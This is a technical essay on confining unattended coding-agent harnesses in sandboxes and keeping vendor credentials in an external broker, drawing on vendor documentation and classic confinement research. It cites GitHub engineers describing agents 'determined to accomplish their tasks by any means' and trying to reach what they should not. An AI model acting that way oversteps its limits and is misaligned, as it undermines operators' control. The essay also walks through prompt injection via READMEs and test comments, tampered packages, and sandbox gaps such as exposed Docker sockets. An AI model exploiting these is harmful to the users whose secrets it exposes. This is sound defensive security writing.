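# Running third-party coding agents in isolation without giving them vendor credentials

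## Coding-agent harnesses and what they inherit from the user

A coding-agent harness is a program that lets a large language model do software work on a computer. The model only produces text. The harness turns that text into file edits, shell commands and network requests, and sends the results back to the model. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A developer usually starts a harness from a terminal, in the project's folder. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and examines the source code of eleven harnesses. One of them, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of roughly 100 lines of Python, while Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust, but both do the same basic job.

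A harness started in the usual way can do almost anything its user can do. It also holds a vendor credential, which is an API key, login token or cloud identity that a model provider accepts as proof of who is calling and who pays. This may be acceptable to a developer at the keyboard, but it is harder to justify when many harnesses from several companies run at once with nobody watching. One alternative is to run each harness in an isolated environment and have a separate service add the credential to its outgoing requests.

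### The loop

Bolin (2026), of OpenAI, describes the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call and the user's request, and sends it to the model over the internet. The model replies with either a final message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. For a tool call, the harness makes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back.

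Codex sends the conversation so far with every request because it does not rely on OpenAI's servers to store earlier ones. If a command prints a password, that password goes to the vendor with the next request and stays in later requests until the harness condenses the history. Each request also carries the credential in its Authorization header, so a harness normally needs access to its credential throughout the session, not only at login.

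Anthropic's documentation of the same loop gives an example in which the user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. On the first turn, the model requests to run the tests with `npm test`, and the harness runs them and returns three failures. On the second, the model requests the contents of `auth.ts` and the test file. On the third, it requests an edit and another test run, which passes. On the fourth, it replies with plain text and the session ends. A larger job, such as reworking a module, can chain dozens of tool calls.

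### What the harness can reach while it fixes a test

A process is a running program. The harness is one process, `npm test` starts another, and the test runner may start several more. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, memory and network hardware. A process cannot open a file or contact another machine directly, so it has to request this from the kernel through a system call. The kernel checks most such requests against the user account that owns the process, and a new process normally runs under the same account as the one that started it. The check is the same whether a person, a test runner or a language model originated the request.

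A harness most obviously inherits the user's access to files. The test run needs the project folder and the programming tools, but the same account can usually also read other projects, cloud logins and SSH keys (the files that open a connection to other servers). Anthropic says in its overview of Claude Code that the harness can run any command the user could run. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff and students that the program comes with no file restrictions configured, so it can reach authentication keys. Claude Code has an optional sandbox for shell commands, but by default it restricts writes to the working directory while letting commands read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. Arrange Act Assert, a practitioner's blog, objects that a process able to read credentials and reach the network can do damage without write access.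 That seems right, and it is easy to miss when the settings panel shows the sandbox as switched on.

The harness adds to these readable files as it works. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result as plain text under the user's home directory, so a new session can read whatever an earlier one printed. Codex also keeps a history file unless the user turns it off.

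An environment variable is a named value that a process receives when it starts and normally passes on to the processes it starts. Developers often store API keys and database passwords in environment variables to keep them out of the code. According to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, as of June 2026 Codex by default gives commands all of the user's variables except those whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The filter checks only names, so a variable called `DATABASE_URL` passes even if its value includes the database password. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes stricter settings, including one that starts each command with no inherited variables, but the user has to choose them.

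The user's other running processes are also partly exposed. A process can normally stop any other process that belongs to the same account. On Linux, it can usually also read their environment variables through `/proc`, a directory where the kernel publishes details of each running process. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes how the company secures agents in its automation service, lists `/proc` with configuration files, SSH keys and logs as places where a misled agent could find secrets.

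A harness can also inherit the user's access to inter-process communication (IPC), the exchange of data between processes. Much of it passes through sockets, which are endpoints that processes open to exchange data on the same machine or between machines. A Unix socket is a local socket that appears in the file system, and a process with the right permission on that file can connect to it. The container program Docker receives commands through a Unix socket, and the service behind it normally runs with administrator rights. An SSH agent, which holds a user's unlocked keys, uses another, so hiding the key files does not help much if the harness can still have the SSH agent use the keys. OpenAI's sample settings for Codex use Docker's socket as their example of a local socket that a user might allow.

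A coding agent can usually reach whatever the user's laptop can, including the public internet, the office network and any service listening on the laptop itself. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as `example.com` into numeric addresses. Because a DNS lookup itself sends a message outside the machine, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends restricting lookups to trusted servers. A proxy receives network requests and forwards them, and can log, change or refuse them on the way. Users often point programs at a proxy by setting an environment variable, but some programs ignore it. According to Anthropic, the built-in `fetch` function of Node.js, a common JavaScript runtime, ignores it by default. Controlling an agent's traffic therefore also requires blocking connections that bypass the proxy.

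The last thing the harness inherits is the user's model login. By default, Codex stores its login in a file in the user's home directory, although it can use the operating system's keychain instead. Running the harness in a container protects the rest of the machine, but not a login stored inside the container. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its own sandbox off, a malicious project can take anything in the container, including Codex credentials.

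Codex normally runs model-generated commands in a sandbox that blocks network access and confines writes to the project. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which are add-on programs that connect to a harness through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude Code's command sandbox does not cover the built-in file tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session). A user who wants all of them behind one boundary has to confine the whole program.

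### Several vendors and no one watching

Using harnesses from more than one company has practical advantages. Models differ in price and in what they do well, and one model can review another's patch. Having alternatives also helps when a product is discontinued. Barbaste and colleagues report that Google ended Gemini CLI service for its consumer tiers on 18 June 2026 in favour of a closed-source successor, Antigravity CLI, while enterprise customers kept their access. Consumer users who depended on Gemini CLI had to change their workflow.

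Some programs can already run harnesses from different vendors. OpenHands, an open-source harness, can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable back ends. Omnigent, which the data company Databricks released in June 2026, drives eleven vendor harnesses through one interface. A program in this role is called a supervisor. It is the trusted program that starts harnesses, gives them tasks, sets their limits and collects their results. A worker is one running harness and every process it starts. The supervisor treats each worker as untrusted.

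The supervisor cannot leave confinement to the harnesses, because their sandboxing differs too much. In the comparison by Barbaste and colleagues, Codex and Gemini CLI have native sandboxes for three operating systems, Claude Code has an opt-in sandbox (based on a source snapshot from March 2026), and Aider, Pi and OpenCode have none. Omnigent adds a uniform sandbox. Workers that share a user account can also read each other's files, so a Claude Code worker can read a Codex login file in the same home directory.

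Running an agent unattended also removes the person who approves each step. The amount of protection lost is debatable, because NVIDIA's security team observes that frequent prompts risk habituating users to approve actions without reading them. Vendors have begun to hand the job to software. According to Anthropic, Claude Code 2.1.283 and later starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Codex can send approval requests to a second agent. A supervisor with twenty workers running overnight has to use a substitute like these or turn the prompts off. Anthropic advises users to reserve the mode that bypasses approval for automated build systems, containers and other isolated environments. Its software development kit also lets a supervisor cap turns and spending, but these caps don't stop a worker from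 reading a key file on its first turn.

### Where harmful actions come from

One source is prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that a model reads, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. Anthropic cites unusual instructions in a project's README file. NVIDIA adds pull requests, the project's change history, instruction files written for agents and replies from MCP servers. In the failing-test example, a comment in the test file would be enough, since the model read that file on its second turn. Vendors train their models to resist such instructions, but Anthropic still recommends controls outside the model, such as a network rule that blocks data transfers even if the model attempts them.

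Malicious code is a separate problem, because it works without misleading the model. Suppose the tests fail because a package is missing, so the model requests `npm install`. Packages can include scripts that run during installation, and a tampered script runs with the rights of the account. A better-behaved model would not help much, because the request was reasonable and a careful reviewer would probably have approved it. NVIDIA explains that the harness can inspect a command before it starts, but cannot see or limit what a subprocess does once control passes to it.

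The model can also do harm without an attacker, either through plain errors, such as deleting the wrong folder, or through persistence. According to Anthropic, Claude typically responds to a refused tool call by trying a different approach or reporting that it cannot proceed. Users often want it to try something else, but that is a poor response when the call was refused for a good reason. GitHub's engineers go further and describe agents as "determined to accomplish their tasks by any means". They give no counts, so this is a report of experience, but they designed their system assuming that an agent will try to read and write things it should not.

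An operating-system boundary applies to all of these cases because the kernel can refuse to open a file regardless of why the request was made. But a worker that stays inside its boundary can still return a bad patch, and NVIDIA explicitly leaves inaccurate or manipulated output for the user to handle, so someone still has to review the code.

### The design in outline

The supervisor starts each worker in a sandbox, which is either a set of restrictions enforced by the host's kernel or a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Each worker has its own clean home directory, which holds the settings its task needs and none of the user's files or logins. Its only route to a model is the model-egress broker ("broker" for short), a service outside the sandbox that checks the worker's model requests, adds the vendor credential and forwards them. Anthropic recommends a proxy of this kind, and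 GitHub already keeps model tokens in a separate container from the agent. Five kinds of evidence bear on whether this arrangement works: design arguments about where a credential should be; documentation and source code, which describe what vendors have built; vulnerability and incident reports, which record where boundaries have failed; operators' tests of particular deployments; and experiments and surveys on the overhead of isolation and whether people use it.

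## The design argument for keeping vendor credentials outside the worker

The argument for holding the vendor credential in a broker is older than coding agents. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists studied how to run a borrowed program on private data without letting it leak or misuse what it could reach. Most of their reasoning also applies to a worker, including what they showed about the limits of the protection.

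### Confining a program that must still communicate

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. The customer can point to wrong output if the service does its job badly, but will generally see no sign that it has passed the data to the service's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. Some of the leaks he described are obvious, such as writing a file to the owner's directory. Others are obscure, such as varying how heavily the service uses the disk so that another program can read the pattern as a message.

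One way to confine a program is to forbid it from calling any other program. Lampson called this "quite impractical", since even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. His workable version lets a confined program call trusted programs, but any untrusted program it calls must be confined too. In a coding-agent system, the trusted programs are the kernel, the supervisor and the broker. Test runners and package scripts must run under the same restrictions as the harness that started them.

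Lampson also noticed that a service can leak data through channels it needs for legitimate reasons. His example was the customer's bill, since the service can encode data in it and the service's owner must receive a copy. A standard form for bills cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and letting the customer determine the bill removes it. A model request can leak far more in the same way, because the harness has to send the model source code and command output. The supervisor cannot dictate the contents without doing the agent's job itself. The project's code therefore cannot be fully confined, but the vendor credential can be, because the worker never needs it for the work itself.

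### Least privilege and the two premises

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), lists least privilege among eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Under this principle, every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit after someone misuses a privilege. A test runner doesn't need a model login, and a harness needs to get answers from a model, which is a smaller privilege than holding the credential.

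Saltzer and Schroeder also described a protected subsystem, which is similar to a broker. Only the subsystem's own programs can access its data, and outside programs can call it only at designated entry points. Their principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access and a dependable way to identify the source of every request. In the present design, each worker identifies itself to the broker with a worker token, a short-lived secret that is valid only at the broker.

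The argument has two premises: any code in the worker can read whatever the harness can read, and nobody can copy a secret from a place where it has never been. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that the readable data includes a key copied from a secrets manager into the environment. Running the harness's commands under a second user account that cannot open the key file would not solve this, because the harness would still hold the key, and the supervisor does not trust the harness either.

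If both conditions hold, no code in the worker can copy the credential out, whether that code comes from a tampered package, a misled model or a flawed harness. This is true regardless of how well the model resists prompt injection or how capable it is, unless it breaks out of the sandbox.

The second premise is almost a tautology, but its "never" is hard to satisfy. The credential must be absent from the worker's files, variables and memory, and from everything else the worker can reach, such as the broker's configuration file and error messages. The conclusion also covers only secrets the operator has removed. If the project folder contains a database password, the worker can read it and put it in a prompt.

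### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing data.

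The user had no right to alter that file, but the compiler did, for another purpose. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to specify which to use for a given write. The programmers added a system call to choose between them, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user would then pass the compiler a reference to a file, and could pass only references they already held.

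A harness started in the user's own account is a deputy of this kind, because it acts with the user's authority on text written by strangers. Removing the credential takes away one authority that a stranger could exploit. But the broker then becomes a deputy too, because it holds a credential that the workers lack and acts on their requests. If a worker could choose the destination, the broker might attach the credential to a request for the wrong server, or for an administrative function of the right one. The broker should therefore fix the permitted destinations and select the credential based on the worker's identity.

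Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack in a small formal language. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the adversary explicitly passes the deputy a reference, but they miss others in which the adversary influences the deputy's choice indirectly. The researchers found restrictions under which capabilities stop every such attack, but these made the language useless for almost all practical purposes. A broker has a similar limit, because a well-formed request to the right destination can still serve an attacker.

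### Stealing a credential and using it

A broker can stop a hijacked worker from stealing the credential but not from using it through the broker. The worker still has a valid worker token, so it can request long, pointless answers at the operator's expense. It can also put any file it can read into a prompt. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any destination on its proxy's allowlist, the list of network destinations the agent may reach. The model provider is in effect always reachable, because the worker needs it to function.

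An operator who already sends source code to a provider has accepted part of the risk of disclosure, but disclosure to a third party is more serious. A worker with direct access to the provider could use an attacker's key and so send data to the attacker's account. Preventing this requires the broker to discard any credential the worker sends and network rules to block every other path to the provider.

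GitHub's engineers point out that an agent without secrets can still flood a repository with pointless issues and pull requests. They treat this as a separate problem from protecting secrets. Their system holds back the agent's changes until the agent exits, then checks whether the workflow's author allowed those kinds of change, how many changes there are and what they contain. For example, an author can set a maximum of three pull requests per run. A broker can put similar limits on model use.

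Theft of a vendor credential is still worse than misuse through the broker. A thief can use the credential from any machine and long after the worker has ended, and none of that use will appear in the supervisor's logs. The supervisor logs misuse through the broker and can end it by revoking the worker's token.

### An illustrative comparison of losses

Saltzer and Schroeder noted that an expiry date or a usage count limits how long a compromised password is useful. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much such limits matter. Suppose a thief can run up 25 dollars of model use per hour. The financial loss is that rate multiplied by the hours until the credential stops working, or the spending cap if that is lower.

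| Stolen secret (illustrative) | Usable for | Spending cap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key valid for 90 days, theft unnoticed | 2,160 hours | none | $54,000 |
| Same key, revoked after three days | 72 hours | none | $1,800 |
| Same key, vendor-side limit of $500 per 30 days | 2,160 hours | $1,500 in total | $1,500 |
| Vendor access token valid for one hour, not renewed | 1 hour | none | $25 |
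| Worker token valid for two hours | 48 minutes, until the cap stops it | $20 | $20 |

Expiry and a cap produce nearly all of the 2,700-fold difference between the top and bottom rows. A vendor can offer both without a broker, so the comparison overstates the broker's benefit. The broker adds a cap for each worker that works the same way for every vendor, and its tokens are useless to a thief who cannot reach the broker.

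The operator needs to cap the fleet's total spending as well as each worker's. If the same tampered package runs in twenty workers, the loss is 400 dollars, and a supervisor that restarts failed workers with new tokens could repeat that loss many times.

A spending cap also does little to protect data. Vendors charge by the token, here meaning a text fragment of about four characters. At an assumed price of 4 dollars per million input tokens, 20 dollars pays for five million tokens, or roughly 20 megabytes of source code, which is more than many whole projects contain.

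### A narrower key inside the worker

An alternative to the broker is to give the worker a key so limited that its theft hardly matters, as OpenAI does in its Agents API. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, OpenAI hosts the harness, while the customer can supply the environment in which commands run. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that an executor program in that environment registers with an environment ID and a restricted key, then opens an outbound connection to receive commands and return results. OpenAI acknowledges that agent-generated code can read this key, but the key only permits connecting environments. Paying for model requests requires the application key, which stays outside the environment.

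This is a good design, and it spares the operator from running a broker for model requests. Its safety comes from the key's narrow scope and not from a short lifetime, since OpenAI doesn't describe the key as short-lived and advises customers to rotate or revoke it when needed. A hijacked environment can still affect spending and disclose data, because its command output goes to the harness and on to the model. The design also depends on OpenAI running the harness. A supervisor that runs Claude Code or Gemini CLI on its own machines has to give each worker some route to a model. For third-party secrets, OpenAI recommends a credential broker where possible. The environment key is weak evidence against keeping powerful credentials outside the worker, because OpenAI keeps its more powerful application key outside the environment.

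Short-lived vendor tokens are a closer alternative because they work with a harness inside the worker. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a scheme in which a program presents a signed identity token from a system the customer already operates, such as a cloud platform. Anthropic checks this token against the customer's rules and returns an access token that lasts between 60 seconds and 24 hours, one hour by default. The customer has no permanent key to store or leak. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* offers a similar exchange for its API and, in beta, for Codex. Administrators can narrow the permissions of the API token. The exchange returns no refresh token, so the program has to present a valid identity at each renewal. The vendor enforces the expiry, and the operator has one fewer service to maintain.

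Short-lived credentials can still grant broad access. By default, Anthropic's access token grants the same access as an API key for the workspace. AWS limits short-term keys for Amazon Bedrock, its hosted-model service, to 12 hours, but those keys have all the permissions of the identity that created them.

Renewal is another weakness because the harness must be able to read the identity token, so any other code in the worker probably can too. A hijacked worker can then keep obtaining new access tokens for as long as it runs. A copied identity token also works outside the worker for a while, unless another control prevents it. Anthropic limits an access token's lifetime to twice the identity token's remaining life. With the default settings and an hour left on the identity token, a thief with a copy could have access for up to 90 minutes.

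OpenAI describes its federation scheme as one for "a trusted workload", so it does not suit the workers, which the supervisor treats as untrusted. The broker is trusted and can log in through federation, so the operator needs no permanent vendor key anywhere.

Scoped credentials and brokers can also work together. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this arrangement for Claude Code on the web. Git runs inside the sandbox and uses a scoped credential to authenticate to a proxy outside it. The proxy verifies the credential and the contents of the request, for example that a push goes only to the configured branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token. For model requests, a worker token serves as the scoped credential.

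### An ordinary login on a trusted machine

Many developers don't need to keep vendor credentials outside the worker. Anthropic says that not every deployment needs maximum security, and contrasts a developer on a laptop with a company that processes customer data. Anthropic's *Authentication* lists ordinary API keys as suitable for local development, prototyping and scripts.

This is reasonable advice for someone who works on familiar code and watches the session. If the code is trustworthy, nothing on the machine is likely to steal the key. If it is not, the model key may be the least serious loss, since the same code could read SSH keys and cloud logins. A spending limit at the vendor can cap the charges from a stolen key. Adding a broker without a sandbox would achieve little, because a worker running under the same user account could probably read the broker's credential too.

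The word "trusted" has to cover the project's own code, every installed package, and every web page or issue that the model reads, and few developers can vouch for all of that. The arrangement also relies on somebody noticing odd behaviour, so it does not suit unattended workers.

### One target in place of many

A broker puts all the credentials in one place, which makes it an attractive target. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism supports this objection. They argue that designers should minimise the mechanisms that many users share and depend on, because a shared mechanism can carry information between users and a mistake in it can harm them all. Anthropic, however, counts storage in one secure location as a benefit of its proxy pattern.

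A single key is probably safer in a broker than copied to every worker. Suppose twenty workers hold the same key and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of compromise. The chance that at least one leaks the key is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, so the broker is safer if its own chance of compromise is lower than that. In practice the workers' risks are not independent, since one tampered package can reach all of them. This correlation lowers the figure, to 1 per cent if they always fail together. Even then, the broker is probably safer, because it runs no agent-written code and installs no project packages. It can also be small enough to inspect line by line, which Saltzer and Schroeder considered necessary for protection mechanisms.

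The objection is stronger when there are several vendors. A compromised Codex worker that holds only an OpenAI key can expose only that key, while a compromised broker could expose every vendor's. The broker also has access to every prompt, and all the workers stop if it fails. The vulnerability reports describe serious flaws in some brokers. An operator can partly address these problems by running a separate broker for each vendor, much as GitHub keeps the credentials for MCP servers in a different container from its model tokens. Some risk remains because each broker still has to process input from workers that may be hostile.

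### Why file isolation and network isolation need each other

The broker is useful only if the sandbox restricts both files and network connections. Anthropic explains that without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys, and without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

The second failure, letting the worker write outside the project folder, is less obvious. NVIDIA gives two examples. A shell startup file such as `~/.zshrc` runs automatically, so a worker that can change it can have code run later outside the sandbox, where the network rules do not apply. A worker that can change git settings can redirect sensitive data to another server. The fix is to have the operating system block writes outside the project folder.

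File isolation alone is not enough, because a worker confined to the project folder can still send out the source code and any passwords in that folder, and it can take commands from an outside server. The broker needs both a file boundary, which keeps the worker from reading the stored credential, and a network boundary, which keeps the worker from bypassing the broker's checks.

Even together, the two leave the model connection open. Anthropic's claim in the same post that sandboxing leaves a successful prompt injection "fully isolated" goes too far, because Anthropic itself warns that an agent can send data to any allowed destination.

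### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, has used similar reasoning to produce a ranked list of controls. The list addresses prompt injection on a developer's machine. The ranking is expert judgement based on the team's experience, and the team gives no counts to support it. The right-hand column shows how each control applies to an unattended worker.

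| Control | NVIDIA's ranking | For an unattended worker |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good destinations | Required | The worker reaches the broker and little else |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Required | The sandbox enforces this for every process |
| Block writes to agent configuration files, wherever they are | Required | The supervisor supplies these files as read-only |
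| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Necessary, since code can copy any secret it can read |
| Sandbox the whole development environment and everything it starts, as its own user where possible | Recommended | The sandbox surrounds the harness as well as its commands |
| Give the sandbox a separate kernel through virtualisation | Recommended | The choice depends on how hostile the code may be |
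| Require user approval for every instance of an exception | Recommended | Nobody is present, so the supervisor refuses |
| Inject secrets without sharing them with the agent | Recommended | The broker does this for the vendor credential |
| Manage the sandbox's life cycle so that code and secrets do not accumulate | Recommended | Each worker starts with a clean home directory |

The rule on configuration files is the strictest. NVIDIA wants only the user to be able to change these files, by hand, with no approval prompt that can override the rule, because hooks and the startup commands of MCP servers often run outside the sandbox.

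NVIDIA recommends secret injection and read blocking but doesn't require them, and it allows a specific exception when a task needs to read an SSH key. Making these controls optional is plausible for an attended laptop, where strict network rules leave an agent few ways to send out a secret it can read. Both should be required for a supervisor that runs workers from several vendors, because a worker can send secrets out through its model connection.

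### Whether an implementation matches its premises

This reasoning cannot show that a particular system satisfies the two premises. Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because the designer must show that they have anticipated every possible threat. Normal use does not expose the gaps, since it seldom includes attempts at forbidden access. For example, a worker can fix failing tests normally even if its sandbox accidentally exposes the broker's configuration file. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

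The remaining questions are factual and depend on the deployment. The supervisor may have passed its own environment variables, including the credential, to the worker. A local socket may let the worker bypass the broker, or an error message may repeat the header that contains the key. An operator can answer these questions only by inspecting and testing the running system, and an update to the harness, sandbox or broker can change the answers.

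## How operating systems and virtual machines confine a whole harness

A shared-kernel sandbox relies on restrictions in the host's kernel. Containers work this way, as do lighter tools on Linux, macOS and Windows. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The supervisor starts it for one worker.

### Namespaces and bubblewrap on Linux

Sandboxing tools on Linux combine several features because Linux has no single sandbox feature. Most of these tools start with namespaces, which give a group of processes a private version of something that processes normally share, such as the arrangement of folders. Anthropic describes a container as having its own view of the files, processes and network, but sending its system calls to the host's kernel.

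| Namespace | What the worker gets | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | Its own arrangement of folders, in which files outside the mounted folders have no path | Every file in the mounted folders |
| Process | Its own list of processes, so it cannot stop the host's | Details of the host's processes, if the worker can still read the host's `/proc` |
| User | Its own set of user accounts, among which it can be the administrator | Parts of the kernel that an ordinary account could not reach |
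| Network | Its own network interfaces and ports, with no outside connection at first | Unix sockets in the mounted folders |

Creating most namespaces requires administrator rights, which Linux divides into units called capabilities. These are different from the capabilities that Hardy preferred. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, a page of the kernel's documentation, explains how ordinary programs can create namespaces without those rights. A program first creates a user namespace, which requires no capability and gives the program every capability inside it. The program then uses those capabilities to create the other namespaces. The capabilities apply only inside the user namespace, so the program can rearrange its own mounts but not the host's.

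Bubblewrap is a small tool that does this for ordinary users, and Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI can all use it. According to OpenAI, Codex has bubblewrap mount the whole file system read-only, remount the project folder as writable, and then make sensitive places inside the project, such as `.git` and `.codex`, read-only again. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex also requests new user, process and network namespaces in the same step.

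Mounting the file system read-only stops the harness from changing the user's SSH keys, but the harness can still copy them. This arrangement suits a harness on a developer's own machine, where compilers and libraries may be anywhere. For an untrusted worker, the supervisor should start from an empty file system and mount only the system's programs, the project and the clean home directory.

Salaün warns that namespaces were not designed for access control and lack fine-grained restrictions. Their complexity can also cause security problems when untrusted processes can manipulate them. Ubuntu 24.04 and later therefore restrict who may create user namespaces, which by default also blocks bubblewrap. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives administrators a rule that exempts bubblewrap but not the commands it runs. When Codex 0.115.0 switched to its own copy of bubblewrap, that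 copy failed on Ubuntu machines with a similar restriction, while the system's copy worked. OpenAI then changed Codex to prefer the system's copy.

### The no-new-privileges flag and seccomp filters

Some Linux programs, such as `sudo`, run with the rights of their owner instead of the rights of the user who started them. A worker that exploited a flaw in one of these programs could gain administrator rights. Once a process sets the no-new-privileges flag, neither it nor its descendants can gain rights by starting another program. The flag does not block the capabilities that come with a new user namespace, so it is only a partial defence.

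A seccomp filter is a set of rules that the kernel checks before it carries out a system call. The rules can test only the call's number and its numeric arguments. A filter can block every attempt to mount a folder or create a certain type of socket, but it cannot block access to one file while allowing access to another, because it cannot read file names. Child processes inherit the filter.

Codex and Claude Code both use seccomp mainly to restrict sockets. Codex adds a seccomp filter for network calls on top of bubblewrap. Claude Code's filter blocks Unix sockets, but Anthropic lists it as optional. Without it, a worker could connect to any Unix socket that the file rules expose. If Docker's socket is exposed, the worker could use it to take control of the host.

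### What Landlock restricts

Landlock is a kernel feature that lets an ordinary process restrict itself and all its future children. The process lists the kinds of action the kernel should control, then adds rules that permit some of them, such as reading and running files under `/usr`. The kernel refuses the rest. The process can add restrictions later but cannot remove any. Landlock needs neither administrator rights nor a user namespace, but an ordinary process must first set the no-new-privileges flag.

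Landlock's first version covered files, and version 4 added rules for TCP ports. Version 6 can stop a process from sending signals to processes outside its sandbox, or from connecting to their abstract Unix sockets, which have no path in the file system. Version 9 covers Unix sockets that have a path, and version 10 covers UDP, which most DNS lookups use. Salaün's October 2026 text describes version 12, which can limit the use of capabilities and namespaces. Salaün's June 2026 edition, for Linux 7.2, stops at version 10, so many hosts probably lack the newest controls.

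Landlock's remaining gaps are significant for a worker that runs under the user's own account. Landlock cannot yet restrict several file operations, including those that read a file's metadata or change its permissions. A worker confined by Landlock alone could learn that a key file exists or change its permissions, even though it could not open the file. Using a separate user account or a mount namespace largely solves the permissions problem. Landlock also does not apply its file rules to files that were open before the sandbox started, so the supervisor has to close its own files before it launches a worker.

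Landlock's network rules are also coarse. They specify a port but not a server, so a rule that allows port 443 allows every website. They cover only TCP and UDP, not the kernel's other protocols. A network namespace is a better fit for a worker that should reach only the broker, because it removes access to all of these protocols at once.

Salaün advises developers to use whatever restrictions the running kernel supports and skip the others. This is sensible for an application that should have some protection on every machine. A supervisor that needs a particular restriction should instead check the version and refuse to start the worker if the kernel is too old to support it.

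### Seatbelt on macOS and restricted tokens on Windows

Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, restricts the worker's actions without changing its view of the system. The kernel checks each action against a profile, a list of rules about files, network connections and other operations. The command `sandbox-exec` starts a program under a profile. According to OpenAI's *Platform sandboxing details*, Codex uses it to run commands under a profile that matches the user's chosen sandbox mode.

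The difference from bubblewrap affects folders created during a session. According to Anthropic, its sandbox tool blocks writes to `.git/hooks`, where git keeps scripts that run automatically. On macOS, the kernel checks each write, so the block also covers a repository that the worker creates mid-session. On Linux, the tool lists the forbidden paths once, at launch, and searches only a few levels deep for nested copies, so it does not protect a repository that the worker clones later. Anthropic advises users to review anything a Linux session created, and a supervisor should do so before it runs git in the returned folder.

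Seatbelt can also break some tools. Anthropic notes that programs written in Go, such as `terraform` and GitHub's `gh`, may fail to verify TLS certificates under Seatbelt. It suggests running them outside the sandbox, but a supervisor cannot allow that for an untrusted worker.

According to OpenAI, Windows has no comparable ready-made tool, so Codex uses restricted tokens. Every Windows process carries an access token that identifies its user and groups, and each file has an access control list of the identities that may read or change it. A restricted token adds a second check. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* explains that both the normal user and at least one identity on the token's restricted list must have permission. If the project folder is the only one that grants write access to any of the listed identities, a command can write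 only there. OpenAI also considered AppContainer, an existing Windows isolation feature, but found it too rigid for work that involves shells, Git and Python.

InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI later redesigned the sandbox. Its setup now creates local Windows accounts, including `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. Commands run under these accounts with restricted tokens, and firewall rules control their network access. Claude Code's sandbox does not support native Windows, so Anthropic directs users to WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. A supervisor that has to treat several vendors' harnesses alike on Windows would do better with WSL2 or a virtual machine than with each vendor's sandbox.

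### Removing the network and leaving one socket open

A worker needs to reach the broker and little else. On Linux, the supervisor can remove all of the worker's network access and then add a single connection. The setup below follows Anthropic's container design, with the broker replacing its proxy.

1. The broker listens on a Unix socket in a folder that the supervisor has created for one worker.
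2. The supervisor starts the worker in a new network namespace and mounts that folder inside the sandbox. Docker's option for this kind of namespace is `--network none`.
3. A small relay program inside the sandbox listens on a local port and copies everything it receives to the Unix socket.
4. The harness's settings give the local port as the model's address. Requests travel from the harness through the relay and the socket to the broker, which contacts the model.

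The socket still works because it belongs to the file system, which the network namespace doesn't cover. Harnesses normally connect to the model at a network address, so the relay provides one. DNS lookups fail inside the sandbox, but the worker doesn't need them because the broker looks up the provider's address. A program that ignores the usual proxy settings can't connect because it has no other route.

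Claude Code's sandbox uses the same method, with the utility `socat` as the relay. OpenAI added a similar bridge to Codex in February 2026. Codex's seccomp filter allows ordinary internet sockets, which lead only to the relay, but refuses new Unix sockets, so a command can't connect to any other Unix socket in a mounted folder. The relay has to run without that filter because it needs a Unix socket to reach the proxy.

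macOS has no network namespaces, so the Seatbelt profile has to forbid every connection except the one to the proxy. A virtual machine can run without any external network interface and communicate with its host through a type of socket called vsock. In each case, the worker can reach only what the program at the other end of the socket allows.

### A sandbox around each command or around the whole harness

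Codex and Claude Code normally sandbox each shell command but not the harness. Each vendor trusts its own harness, which holds the credential and connects to the model. An advantage of this arrangement is that the sandbox can block all network access for commands while the harness stays connected.

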